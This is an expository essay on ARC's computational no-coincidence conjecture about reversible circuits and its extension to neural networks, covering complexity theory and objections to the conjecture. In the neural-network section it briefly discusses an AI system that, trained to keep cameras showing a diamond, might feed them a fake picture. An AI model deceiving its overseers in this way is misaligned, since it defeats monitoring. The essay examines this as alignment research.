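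Four-wise independence rules out this test, and Gay and colleagues wrote that all known efficient attacks on such permutations fail once it holds. In 2004, Shlomo Hoory and colleagues conjectured that four-wise independence is always enough to make a permutation pseudorandom, provided the permutation is built from simple local steps. William He and Ryan O'Donnell pointed out that, if the conjecture holds, random circuits with a depth of about n, up to logarithmic factors, are pseudorandom. ARC gives the same depth when it introduces its estimate for P.

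The 2004 conjecture is false. In *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) constructed a local random step that gives four-wise independence when repeated but never becomes pseudorandom. The same holds for k-wise independence, for any fixed k. The step is local in that each output bit depends on only a few input bits, but it can change all the wires at once. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba then refuted the corresponding conjecture for quantum circuits, using gates that act on at most two quantum bits.

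Both counterexamples use specially designed steps, so neither refutes Gowers's conjecture about gates chosen uniformly at random. But they rule out the general argument that would have derived pseudorandomness from the proved results. The remaining support for the conjecture is that nobody has found an efficient way to tell a long random reversible circuit from a random permutation.

Even a proof of Gowers's conjecture would not settle much about ARC's conjecture. Detecting that a circuit has P would take about 2ⁿ tries, which is too many for a polynomial-time algorithm, so a family of circuits could all have P and still be pseudorandom. Hilton called the rarity of P a very weak consequence of pseudorandomness, but this only follows if the circuits also pass tests that take exponential time, so the argument from pairwise independence is safer.

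Pseudorandomness also concerns an observer who sees only inputs and outputs, as Canetti and colleagues stress about random reversible circuits. ARC's verifier is given the whole circuit, so it could find structure that no amount of testing would reveal, and the conjecture depends on this ability.

### What ARC saw in small circuits

In the discussion of the conjecture, one reader asked why there should be a short argument explaining why P holds for a particular circuit drawn at random from all the reversible circuits of depth n that have P. ARC answered that in some experiments with small circuits, those drawn this way had very obvious structure, and one could see that P held just by looking at the diagram. ARC added that this left the question open for large circuits, where its belief rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle.

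ARC gave no further details, such as how many wires the circuits had or how many circuits it examined. But we should expect this result, given the earlier calculation about wires that only get flipped. Suppose n = 4, so that the circuit has 12 wires and four layers, with the same gates as before. About 1 circuit in 750,000 has P because its gates flip one of the last four wires an odd number of times and otherwise leave that wire alone. The default estimate for having P by chance is about 1 in 26 million. A circuit drawn at random from those with P is therefore much more likely to have this simple structure than to have P by chance, and the gap widens rapidly as n grows.

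For the same reason, random draws are a poor way to look for counterexamples. They usually produce the most common kinds of structure, which tend to be the simplest, but the conjecture requires advice for every circuit with P. For example, a circuit could read two numbers from its first 2n wires and multiply them, using some of the last n wires as working space. It would then flip the last bit unless both numbers were greater than 1 and their product was a fixed prime, and finally undo the multiplication. No two such numbers exist, so the last bit always flips and the circuit has P. We can explain this briefly by labelling the parts of the circuit and noting that the fixed number is prime. But a random draw would almost never produce such a circuit, let alone one whose reason for having P is harder to state.

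## What would follow if the conjecture were true or false

The multiplying circuit at the end of the last section has P because a certain number is prime. Almost any other fact of the form "no input does this" could replace that one, so deciding whether a circuit has P is as hard as any problem in coNP.

### Putting a formula inside a circuit

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proves this in a footnote. For any formula F with n letters, ARC builds a circuit with 3n wires, divided into three blocks of n. The first block holds values for the letters. The circuit flips every bit of the last block if those values make F false, and otherwise changes nothing. Running the circuit twice restores the input, so it is reversible.

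Only inputs with zeros throughout the last block matter for P. If the values make F true, the last block stays at zero and the input violates P. If they make F false, the block turns into ones. The circuit therefore has P exactly when F is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true.

ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here by mistake. With that word, the argument would show that P is as hard as any problem in NP. But P is a coNP property, because one violating input proves that a circuit lacks it, and if a coNP problem were as hard as every problem in NP, then NP and coNP would be equal.

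The two small formulas from the opening section illustrate both cases. The satisfiable one has three letters, so its circuit has nine wires. The values 1, 0, 1 make it true, so the circuit leaves 101000000 unchanged and lacks P. The unsatisfiable one has two letters, and its circuit turns the last two zeros into ones whatever the first two bits are.

Gates that act on only three wires can do all this, because the last block starts at zero in every input that matters. Most of the block can therefore serve as spare wires. Toffoli and NOT gates use these to compute whether F is true, and another gate flips the remaining wire if F is false. Repeating the earlier gates in reverse order then resets the spare wires to zero. A single flipped bit is enough for P. If the block is too short, we can lengthen it by adding letters that have no effect on F.

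The proof takes more work when no wire has a known starting value. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) deals with this case for the question of whether two reversible circuits agree on every input. The result limits explanations that consist of a list of local changes to a circuit. A finite set of local rules, such as deleting two neighbouring gates that undo each other, can turn any circuit of Toffoli gates into any equivalent one. A list of cancelling gates explained the padded circuit in the opening section, but unless NP equals coNP, some pairs of equivalent circuits need more than polynomially many steps.

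### Why 1% makes such a difference

If V rejected every circuit without P, whatever the advice, then every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence that a computer could check quickly, namely the advice for the circuit built from it. This would put coNP inside NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" would put NP inside coNP, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if the two classes are equal, such a V exists. The 100% version of the conjecture is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC, like most theorists, believes is false.

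The 99% version is easier to believe because the circuits in ARC's proof don't look random. Their gates never change the first two blocks, which V can check by reading the circuit. V can then accept every circuit of this form without determining whether its formula is satisfiable. When n = 16, the chance that every gate in a random circuit leaves even one given wire unchanged is about 1 in 10^472, so accepting these circuits uses almost none of V's 1% allowance.

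To use the hardness of P to argue against the conjecture, someone would have to disguise the formula's circuit so well that V couldn't distinguish it from a random circuit, even with advice. But a description of how the circuit was disguised might itself be advice that lets V distinguish the two.

This leniency depends on P being rare. A commenter on ARC's post pointed out that some distributions must produce circuits with P exactly 1% of the time. V has to accept all of those, and since it may accept only 1% of circuits, it would have to reject all the rest. If such a distribution could produce every circuit, V's task would be as hard as proving NP = coNP. ARC replied that the conjecture is meant for natural distributions, where it expects P to be exponentially rare.

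### What a refutation would prove

If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, provided that fewer than 1% of large random circuits have property P. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ. It would also prove that the class P, which contains the yes-or-no questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, differs from NP. A polynomial-time algorithm that answers a question also answers its opposite, so if the class P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP.

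Refuting ARC's conjecture would prove P ≠ NP, which theorists have been trying to do since the 1970s, so the lack of a refutation is very weak evidence for the conjecture. A refutation should be even harder than proving P ≠ NP, because a proof that NP ≠ coNP would not be enough. That proof would show only that every V that accepts all circuits with property P also accepts some circuit without it. A refutation has to show that every such V accepts more than 1% of random circuits, for infinitely many sizes.

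This barrier applies only to unconditional refutations. Someone could still try to prove that the conjecture is false if NP and coNP differ, or if a certain cipher is secure. Most theorists would take such a proof as strong evidence against the conjecture.

### Counterexamples that nobody could exhibit

Another commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, and confirming it would require a proof that every circuit in the family has P. But that proof would have a fixed length, so it could serve as advice for the whole family.

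The argument works for any family that a fast program can generate. The advice would consist of the program, the value of n and the proof. V would check the proof, run the program and confirm that it produces the given circuit. If the axioms behind the proof are sound, this check would never lead V to accept a circuit that lacks P.

Eric Neyman of ARC replied that this covers only constructive proofs. Someone might prove that every V misses some circuit with P without being able to construct one. Complexity theory has well-known results of this kind. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that there are far fewer small circuits than functions of n bits, so most functions need circuits of exponential size, but his proof doesn't identify any of these functions. A refutation of ARC's conjecture could also use different circuits for different Vs.

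In 1989, Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák made a conjecture of a similar form about proof systems, which are fast methods of checking proofs that a formula is true for all values of its variables. NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has short proofs of all such formulas. They conjectured that no proof system is the best, even if we ignore polynomial differences in proof length. As Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) explain in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, the conjecture would imply that NP ≠ coNP, but it gives no known way to build a better system than a given one.

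ARC's conjecture could fail in a similar way. It requires a single V, and therefore a single language for describing every kind of structure that can produce P. Perhaps every such language misses some structure that a richer one could describe. V can make mistakes, so it is less constrained than a proof system, but nobody has shown that this is enough to avoid the problem.

### True but perhaps unprovable

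If the conjecture is true, ARC expects it to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that ZFC can neither prove nor refute it. Sound axioms can't refute a true statement, so ARC is in effect expecting that the conjecture has no proof in ZFC.

Proving that a particular V works would require showing that there aren't infinitely many circuits that have P by luck. A few would do no harm, because V could contain a list of them. The default estimate makes it overwhelmingly unlikely that there are any from n = 16 onwards. But nothing seems to rule them out, just as nothing seems to rule out Conway's sequence returning to 8. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific V that very probably works.

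This reasoning assumes that V looks for structure, but a cruder V might be easier to handle. Suppose a fast algorithm could find an input that violates P for 99% of random circuits. V could run the algorithm and accept whenever it failed. Since a circuit with P has no such input, V would always accept it, whether it had P by luck or for a reason. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and the designers of some hash functions rely on such searches being hard. If someone found one, the conjecture would be true, but we would learn nothing about explanations. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

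### Reducing the mistakes

If we could improve any V until it made no mistakes, the conjecture would be as implausible as NP = coNP. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, the March 2025 post about running V twice, explores how far V could be improved.

A circuit counts as a mistake if it lacks P but some advice makes V accept it. Recognising mistakes is an NP problem, because a violating input and the misleading advice together prove that a circuit is a mistake. ARC's reduction translates every NP problem into the question of whether a circuit lacks P. It therefore gives a fast translation that turns every mistake into a circuit without P and every other circuit into one with P.

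A mistake then gets past the improved verifier only if V is also wrong about the translation. De Bona's Reduction-Regularity assumption says that V catches enough mistakes this way. More precisely, there is a fixed number δ above zero such that, for any NP problem covering at most 1% of the circuits without P, some translation sends at least a share δ of the covered circuits to circuits the problem doesn't cover. Recognising V's mistakes is one such problem. After m rounds, mistakes make up at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m of the circuits without P. If δ is one half, fourteen rounds bring the share below one in a million.

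The bound on the running time grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If V takes linear time and each translation takes quadratic time, fourteen rounds give a bound equal to the circuit's size to the power 2¹⁴, or 16,384. For a circuit with 1,000 gates, that is about 10^49,152 steps. The bound is still polynomial in the circuit's size, because the exponent is fixed once we choose ε, the share of mistakes we allow. But it grows exponentially with 1/ε.

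De Bona finds the assumption reasonable. One could translate each mistake into a formula and then turn the formula into a circuit, which would probably remove whatever caused the mistake. But using ARC's reduction for the second step might not help, because it always produces circuits that leave two-thirds of their wires unchanged, and V can accept all of those. With such a V and that translation, δ would be zero and extra rounds would not help. The assumption requires a translation that produces circuits V can't accept merely because they are unusual.

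Hilton commented that an unconditional proof of amplification with this overhead would not greatly lower confidence in the principle. Amplification with a smaller overhead would be more of a threat. An older version of De Bona's post used a stronger assumption, under which the overhead might grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman pointed out that this would allow a V that makes no mistakes. There are about 10^27,907 circuits with n = 16, so if the share of mistakes is smaller than 1 in 10^27,907, there are none. The base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 93,000, so the overhead would be manageable. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP.

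Neyman doubted that anyone could easily show such an equivalence, and De Bona admitted that a further assumption it needs is "quite optimistic". Neyman's guess that the share of mistakes could be exponentially small is far more modest. For n = 100, V might then be wrong about one random circuit in 10³⁰. But there are about 10^8,392,500 circuits of that size, so V could still be wrong about an enormous number of them.

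De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, and argues that the amplified version should lower our confidence in the original, though it isn't clear by how much.

### Random formulas and random strings

Complexity theorists have long studied whether short evidence can distinguish random objects from exceptional ones. Some of their conclusions are pessimistic, but those conclusions concern a different kind of mistake.

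Suppose a formula has 1,000 letters, each true or false, and 6,000 random brackets, each joining three letters, some of them negated, with "or". A given choice of values makes each bracket true with probability 7/8, so the expected number of choices that make every bracket true is 2^1,000 × (7/8)^6,000, or about 10^(−47). There is almost certainly no such choice, but proving this seems to be hard. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that nearly all large formulas of this kind need exponentially long proofs in resolution, a standard proof system. In the notes *refuting NCP*, Westover considers this a possible problem for the no-coincidence principle, but grants that some other kind of proof might be shorter.

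An unsatisfiable formula would not be a counterexample here, even if there were no short proof of any kind that it is unsatisfiable, because the default estimate already predicts this and there is nothing to explain. A satisfiable formula would be surprising, but the values that satisfy it would be short evidence that it is satisfiable.

A random formula with only 1,000 brackets is almost certainly satisfiable, so an unsatisfiable one would be surprising. A verifier of ARC's kind exists for this case, but only because a simple procedure finds satisfying values for nearly all of these formulas. V can accept whenever the procedure fails, like the crude V for circuits described earlier.

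Steven Rudich made a related conjecture in 1997 about generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. A string's seed is short evidence that it came from the generator. He conjectured that for some generators there is no comparable evidence that a string did not come from them, even for a modest share of random strings. His conjecture is compatible with ARC's, which never requires evidence that an object is random.

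| Task | Must accept, given the right advice | Must reject, whatever the advice | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving P (the 100% version) | Every circuit with P | Every circuit without P | None |
| ARC's conjecture | Every circuit with P | 99% of random circuits | Accepting some circuits without P |
| Certifying random formulas as unsatisfiable | Most random formulas | Every satisfiable formula | Rejecting some unsatisfiable formulas |
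| Certifying that strings did not come from a generator | A fair share of random strings | Every string from the generator | Rejecting many random strings |

### Autumn 2026

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of ARC's conjecture by early December 2026, although AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory that autumn. In October, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this result implies many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

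Theorists had regarded the result on permanents as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his probability of P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the announcement. By the next day, OpenAI had also proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, and Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". Such a proof would remove one of the obstacles to refuting ARC's conjecture, but would not itself refute it.

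An internal OpenAI model has already found a counterexample to another of ARC's conjectures, which ARC had worked on for about six months, according to Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The conjecture is about estimating averages more efficiently than by sampling. The counterexample strictly applies only to a version that counts how often an algorithm looks something up in a random table. Hilton and colleagues think the main version, about ordinary computation, is very likely false too, but say that disproving it may require an assumption about computational hardness.

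## From circuits to neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares about its circuit conjecture mainly because of an argument about trained neural networks. The argument has four steps:

1. A trained network has a far lower loss on its training data than a network with random weights.
2. By the default estimate, which treats the weights as random, such a low loss would be an outrageous coincidence.
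3. Outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.
4. Therefore some structure in the weights explains the low loss.

Gowers's principle is about mathematics, and it applies to neural networks because a network with fixed weights is a mathematical object whose loss on a fixed set of data is a number that anyone can calculate. The first step is an observation. Whether the second is true depends on how much data there is, although it looks obvious. The third is the principle itself, which nobody has proved in a form that covers networks.

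### How surprising is a low loss?

A simple digit-recognition network might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image), 100 units in a middle layer and ten outputs. If a random network's answers were independent guesses, it would get about 1,000 out of 10,000 images right, with a standard deviation of 30. A trained network might get 9,700 right, which is 290 standard deviations above the default estimate. The probability of doing so well by guessing is about 1 in 10^9,130.

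Hilton's counting rule also takes into account how many networks there are. This network has 79,400 weights. With 32 bits per weight, there are about 10^764,900 networks of this shape, and we should expect about 10^755,700 of them to get 97% of the images right by chance. So a low loss on 10,000 images is not an outrageous coincidence by Hilton's rule.

Each extra image makes success about eight times less likely, so the expected number of networks that succeed by luck falls below one at about 840,000 images. A good digit network would pass this test, because it also gets most new images right and we can draw as many as we like. But ARC states its first step in terms of the training data, and a network can do well on a small training set by memorising it, as the next section discusses.

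Large language models pass this test more easily. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, so 16 trillion bits are enough to specify it. Suppose also that it gives each word in a ten-trillion-word text a probability about a thousand times higher than a random network would. The gain is then about 10 bits per word, or 100 trillion bits in total, which is far more than the model's 16 trillion.

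### "It was trained to"

The same weights would have the same low loss wherever they came from, so the coincidence still needs explaining even though the purpose of training was to lower the loss.

Explanations by purpose also leave out the details that matter most for safety. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, discusses these explanations in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. We expect to find food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stacking shelves is their job, and we can expect this without knowing where the food came from. But suppose an AI system that guards a diamond is trained so that the security cameras always show the diamond in place. The explanation "it was trained to do this, and it is good at it" is equally true of a system that protects the diamond and one that feeds the cameras a fake picture.

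Sometimes the only explanation for a network's behaviour is how its weights were chosen. Suppose a program draws random weights a million times and keeps the set with the highest average output. The selected network's average will be unusually high, but its weights may have no feature that accounts for this. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center allows an explanation to state that the weights came from such a search, even though nobody could check this by looking at the weights. In its view, an explanation should leave out accidents but include any odd randomness that training introduced.

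The circuit conjecture does not allow this kind of advice, because an advocate could claim that any given circuit was found by searching. The verifier must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advocate claims.

Trial and error couldn't produce a good network. A computer that performs 10²⁶ operations can try at most 10²⁶ networks, so it is unlikely to find one much rarer than 1 in 10²⁶, which is far short of the 1 in 10^9,130 required. Training succeeds because it adjusts the network in response to its errors, and each adjustment builds on earlier ones. ARC wants to describe the structure that accumulates from these adjustments.

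### What if the structure is a lookup table?

That structure might be dull. In the discussion of ARC's post, a reader asked whether it would count as an explanation to say that the network interpolates between entries in a compressed lookup table of its training data. The reader expected something like this to be roughly true of language models, because predicting text well takes a vast amount of knowledge and many words take little intelligence to predict.

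Neyman in effect answered yes. ARC expected an explanation to model the distribution of the network's activations and to include learned regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", in that model. Neyman added that ARC had not fully worked out this idea. The reader replied that such an explanation would miss the hard part of alignment, which includes recognising harmful outputs and anticipating situations that no dataset covers.

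ARC's argument therefore still holds despite the objection, but its conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the explanation could be little more than a list of learned facts. ARC does limit the explanation to a length proportional to the number of weights, for two reasons. First, it wants to train the explanation alongside the network with a similar amount of compute. Second, by the no-coincidence principle, it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object had far more independent structure than its size allowed. For example, our digit network takes 2.5 million bits to specify, so by the counting rule we should not expect any network of that size to have ten million bits' worth of unrelated surprising features.

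Matolcsi worries that if an explanation may contain unexplained facts, it is unclear where to stop explaining. Someone who accepts without further explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack" could accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" in the same way. Explaining too much is also a problem, because a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. A program that looked for the deepest explanation could spend its time rediscovering gravity and never reach the facts that bear on deception.

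In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that it had changed its position. ARC used to think it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source. For instance, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, and get a more accurate answer than playing a batch of games would give.

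The researcher would prefer facts about the data to be simple, though this isn't a precise rule. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The new position is still easier to test, because ARC could no longer blame a failure in a purely computational system on brute facts about the world.

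### Finding a property to test

To turn the argument about networks into a conjecture, we need a surprising property, as with circuits, and low loss is the obvious candidate. One reader of ARC's post suggested choosing a program that generates text with some pattern. The property would be that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a low average loss on that text. The verifier would have to accept every transformer with this property, given the right advice, and reject 99% of random ones.

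But a verifier could probably do this without learning anything about the transformer's structure. The advice would be the random choices that make the program produce a particular long text. The verifier would generate the text, run the transformer on it and accept if the loss was low. This would work because a transformer with a low average loss must do at least that well on some text, and a random one should do badly on every text. ARC abandoned its first statement about circuits because of a similar shortcut.

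Property P avoids the shortcut because it concerns something that never happens, so we can't establish it from a single run. To adapt P to neural networks, we need random networks that behave like random functions. Otherwise the default estimate would be wrong, as it was for deep random circuits made of AND and OR gates, which usually give a constant output.

### When two inputs lose touch

In October 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson worked out which random networks behave in this way. They followed pairs of inputs through a multilayer perceptron with random weights. In each layer, a unit computes a weighted sum z₁ for the first input and z₂ for the second. Let k be the correlation between z₁ and z₂ over the random choice of weights. If k is 1, the layer responds to both inputs in the same way, and if k is 0, the two responses are unrelated.

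When the layers are very wide, z₁ and z₂ behave like a pair of Gaussian variables, meaning that they follow the bell curve. If we scale the weights to keep the variance at 1, the correlation in the next layer is

C(k) = average of φ(z₁) × φ(z₂) ÷ average of φ(z)²,

where φ is the activation function. This is because the next layer adds up the activations with new random weights, so the correlation between the new sums depends only on the average product of the activations.

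To see how C(k) behaves, we can write φ as a combination of Hermite polynomials:

φ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂(z² − 1) + a₃(z³ − 3z) + …

These polynomials are useful because the average product of two different ones is zero for Gaussian variables, even when z₁ and z₂ are correlated. For two copies of the nth polynomial, one in z₁ and one in z₂, the average product is n! × kⁿ. Multiplying out therefore leaves one term for each power of k:

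C(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + p₃k³ + …, where pₙ = n! × aₙ² ÷ average of φ(z)².

None of these coefficients is negative, and they add up to 1, because two identical inputs always give identical results.

The first coefficient, p₀, is the square of φ's average value, divided by the average of φ². If φ does not average to zero, p₀ is positive, and even two unrelated inputs have a correlation of p₀ after one layer. If φ averages to zero, p₀ is zero and every other term contains at least one factor of k. Unless φ is linear, some terms contain more than one, so C(k) is closer to zero than k is, and the correlation shrinks with every layer. A linear φ has only the term p₁k, with p₁ = 1, so the correlation never changes.

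Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the outputs of a very wide random network become nearly independent as the depth grows if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero for Gaussian inputs. The theorem excludes pairs of network inputs that are multiples of each other.

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and

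C(k) = 0.318 + 0.5k + 0.159k² + …

The graph of C(k) curves upwards and has a slope of 1 at k = 1, so C(k) is greater than k everywhere below that point. The correlation therefore keeps rising towards 1, and a deep random ReLU network responds to almost every input in nearly the same way. Deep random circuits of AND and OR gates have the same defect. The estimate for the digit network needs correcting if the network is deep, because a random network's answers to different images are not independent.

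Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU's output removes the constant term. The other coefficients then have to grow so that they still add up to 1, which gives

C(k) = 0.733k + 0.233k² + …

Each layer now multiplies small correlations by about 0.73. The table shows what happens to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

| Layers | Correlation with plain ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
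| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, needs no shift because its positive and negative halves cancel. It shrinks small correlations more slowly, to about 0.93 of their size with each layer.

### How wide is wide enough?

The Gaussian description is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For a network of finite width n, Dunbar and Aaronson use a perturbative expansion, which starts from the Gaussian case and adds corrections in powers of 1/n. They take the expansion from a 2022 textbook on deep learning theory by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, and drop the terms of order 1/n² and smaller.

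The remaining dependence between a network's outputs shrinks only as an inverse power of its width, whereas in random reversible circuits of polynomial size it is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson say that a network may need exponential width to match this. But such a network would be about as large as a full table of its outputs, so a verifier that runs in polynomial time in the size of the network could check every input and would not need a short explanation.

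### The network conjecture and its count

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of ARC's conjecture for networks, without taking a position on whether it is true. Their networks have n inputs, n outputs and layers of width n, with Gaussian random weights and tanh activations. The depth is proportional to log n. Two inputs that differ in only one place start with a correlation of 1 − 2/n, and with tanh the gap grows by at most about 18% per layer, so the network needs roughly that depth to separate them.

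In the network version, P is the property that no input of only 1s and −1s makes all n output numbers negative. The rest follows ARC's wording.

This wording can't be right, because P is not rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output. On average, then, one input violates P. If the outputs are close to independent, the probability that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

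The verifier would have to accept about 37% of random networks under the first condition, but the second allows it to accept at most 1%. ARC's property is far rarer because it involves 2²ⁿ inputs. The network version involves only 2ⁿ inputs, so it resembles ARC's example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged, where the chance that P holds is also 37%.

The inputs come in opposite pairs, which the theorem excludes. Because tanh is an odd function, reversing every sign in the input reverses every sign in the output. But the probability is still about 1/e, because there are half as many pairs as inputs and each pair is twice as likely to include a violation.

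We can also reach this conclusion without assuming that the outputs are independent. Each output has one of 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs. If we flip the signs of all the last-layer weights that lead to one output number, that number changes sign for every input, and the new network is exactly as likely as the old one. The all-negative pattern is therefore as likely to be missing as any other, so the probability of P equals the average share of patterns that no input produces.

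If 2ⁿ inputs are mapped at random to 2ⁿ patterns, about 37% of the patterns receive no input. If some patterns are more likely than others, even more receive none. For P to be as rare as the conjecture requires, nearly every input would need its own pattern, as in a reversible circuit. A network that behaves like a random function lacks this property.

As published, the conjecture therefore fails for a reason unrelated to explanations. We can repair it by giving the network fewer outputs than inputs. With 2n inputs and n outputs, each of the 2²ⁿ possible inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance, so the default estimate is e^(−2ⁿ), the same as for ARC's circuits.

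For example, a network with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and 30 layers of about 100 units each has about 300,000 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are roughly 10^2,900,000 such networks. The default chance of P is about 1 in 10^(4.9 × 10¹⁴), so by Hilton's rule there should be a reason whenever such a network has P.

Some reasons would be easy to state. For example, if the last-layer weights for one output are the negatives of those for another, the two outputs always have opposite signs, so they can never both be negative. The advice would name the two outputs, and the verifier would compare their weights.

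The repaired conjecture would also need a proof that P is rare among random networks of polynomial width. Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem does not provide one, because it describes small sets of inputs up to errors of order 1/n, while P depends on 2²ⁿ inputs at once.

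## Facts that may have no short reason

The conjectures about circuits and networks both assume that a surprising fact has a reason. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post called the general principle "almost certainly false". Some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break, and some theorems have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

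Hilton answered that only surprising facts need a reason, and that a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. This answer works well against some of the best-known examples and less well against others.

### Digits that are true for no reason

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, and he regards the values of its digits as facts that are true for no reason. Ω is the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit eventually stops when run. The tossing ends when the program is complete, and the programming language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one.

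If we knew the first 100 binary digits of Ω, we could work out which programs of up to 100 bits ever stop. We would run all programs side by side and keep a total, adding 2⁻ᵏ whenever a program of k bits stops. Once the total reaches the value given by the 100 digits, any program of up to 100 bits that is still running will run for ever, because stopping would push the total above Ω. Chaitin proved that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n digits, and that axioms that take n bits to write down can be used to prove the values of only about n digits.

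But no digit of Ω is surprising. With no other information, we would expect each digit to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the digits fit that expectation. If the first million were all zeros, we would want a reason, but Chaitin's theorem rules this out because a short program could print them. Goldbach's conjecture may also be true without a proof, but its truth would not be surprising either. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) points out that it would be an outrageous coincidence if the conjecture were false.

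Another reader voted against ARC's conjecture, arguing that a coincidence will eventually happen given enough chances. There are infinitely many sizes of circuit, but the chances shrink so fast as circuits grow that their sum is tiny. By the default estimate, the expected number of circuits that have P by luck, totalled from n = 16 onwards, is about 10^(−555).

### A theorem with only long proofs

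In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel observed that a stronger set of axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. One example is the statement "No proof of this statement in ordinary arithmetic has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If a proof that short existed, the statement would be false and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the statement is true. Arithmetic can also prove it, by checking that no text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it, but this takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

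The statement still has a short reason, which we have just given. That reason assumes that arithmetic proves only truths, which arithmetic itself cannot prove. So Hilton's point that a reason need not be a proof in some fixed system holds here.

The length of a known proof is an even weaker guide. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after 167 years of failed attempts. But a short heuristic argument for the hypothesis already existed. If whether a whole number has an even or odd count of prime factors behaves like a coin toss, the difference between the two totals up to x should grow only about as fast as √x, and that growth rate is equivalent to the hypothesis. First proofs also tend to get shorter over time. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* carried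 a report on mathematicians racing to simplify proofs found by AI.

The critical reader still objected that any system of heuristic arguments must have its own Gödel statement, which would look like a coincidence. To test this against a given version of ARC's verifier, V, we can imagine a circuit C that reads an advice string from its input and violates the property P exactly when V would accept C with that advice. If V rejects all advice, C has P and V fails to detect it.

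A proof system would be stuck at this point, but V can accept C. C then lacks P, so V is wrong, which the conjecture allows for circuits that don't look random. It is also doubtful that anyone could build C, because it would have to contain a simulation of V reading the whole of C, and that would normally take more gates than C has.

Gödel's method therefore does not refute the conjecture, but it does not resolve the earlier worry that no single language can describe every kind of structure.

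### Machines with no shortcut

The same reader preferred a view associated with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, based on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome much faster than running it would. On this view, most true statements have no better explanation than "we checked it and it's true".

Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, with no visible pattern. In *The Slowdown Theorem*, Gorard (2018) proves that some idealised physical systems are irreducible. But not every process is irreducible. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram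 notes that theorists in the 1960s found computations that one can speed up without limit.

Rule 30 doesn't contradict the principle, because the successive values of its middle cell look like coin tosses, which we would expect by default. Programs that run for a very long time and then stop are better candidates for counterexamples. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape while switching between a few internal states. There are about 17 trillion machines with five states and two symbols. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that the longest any of them runs before stopping is 47,176,870 steps.

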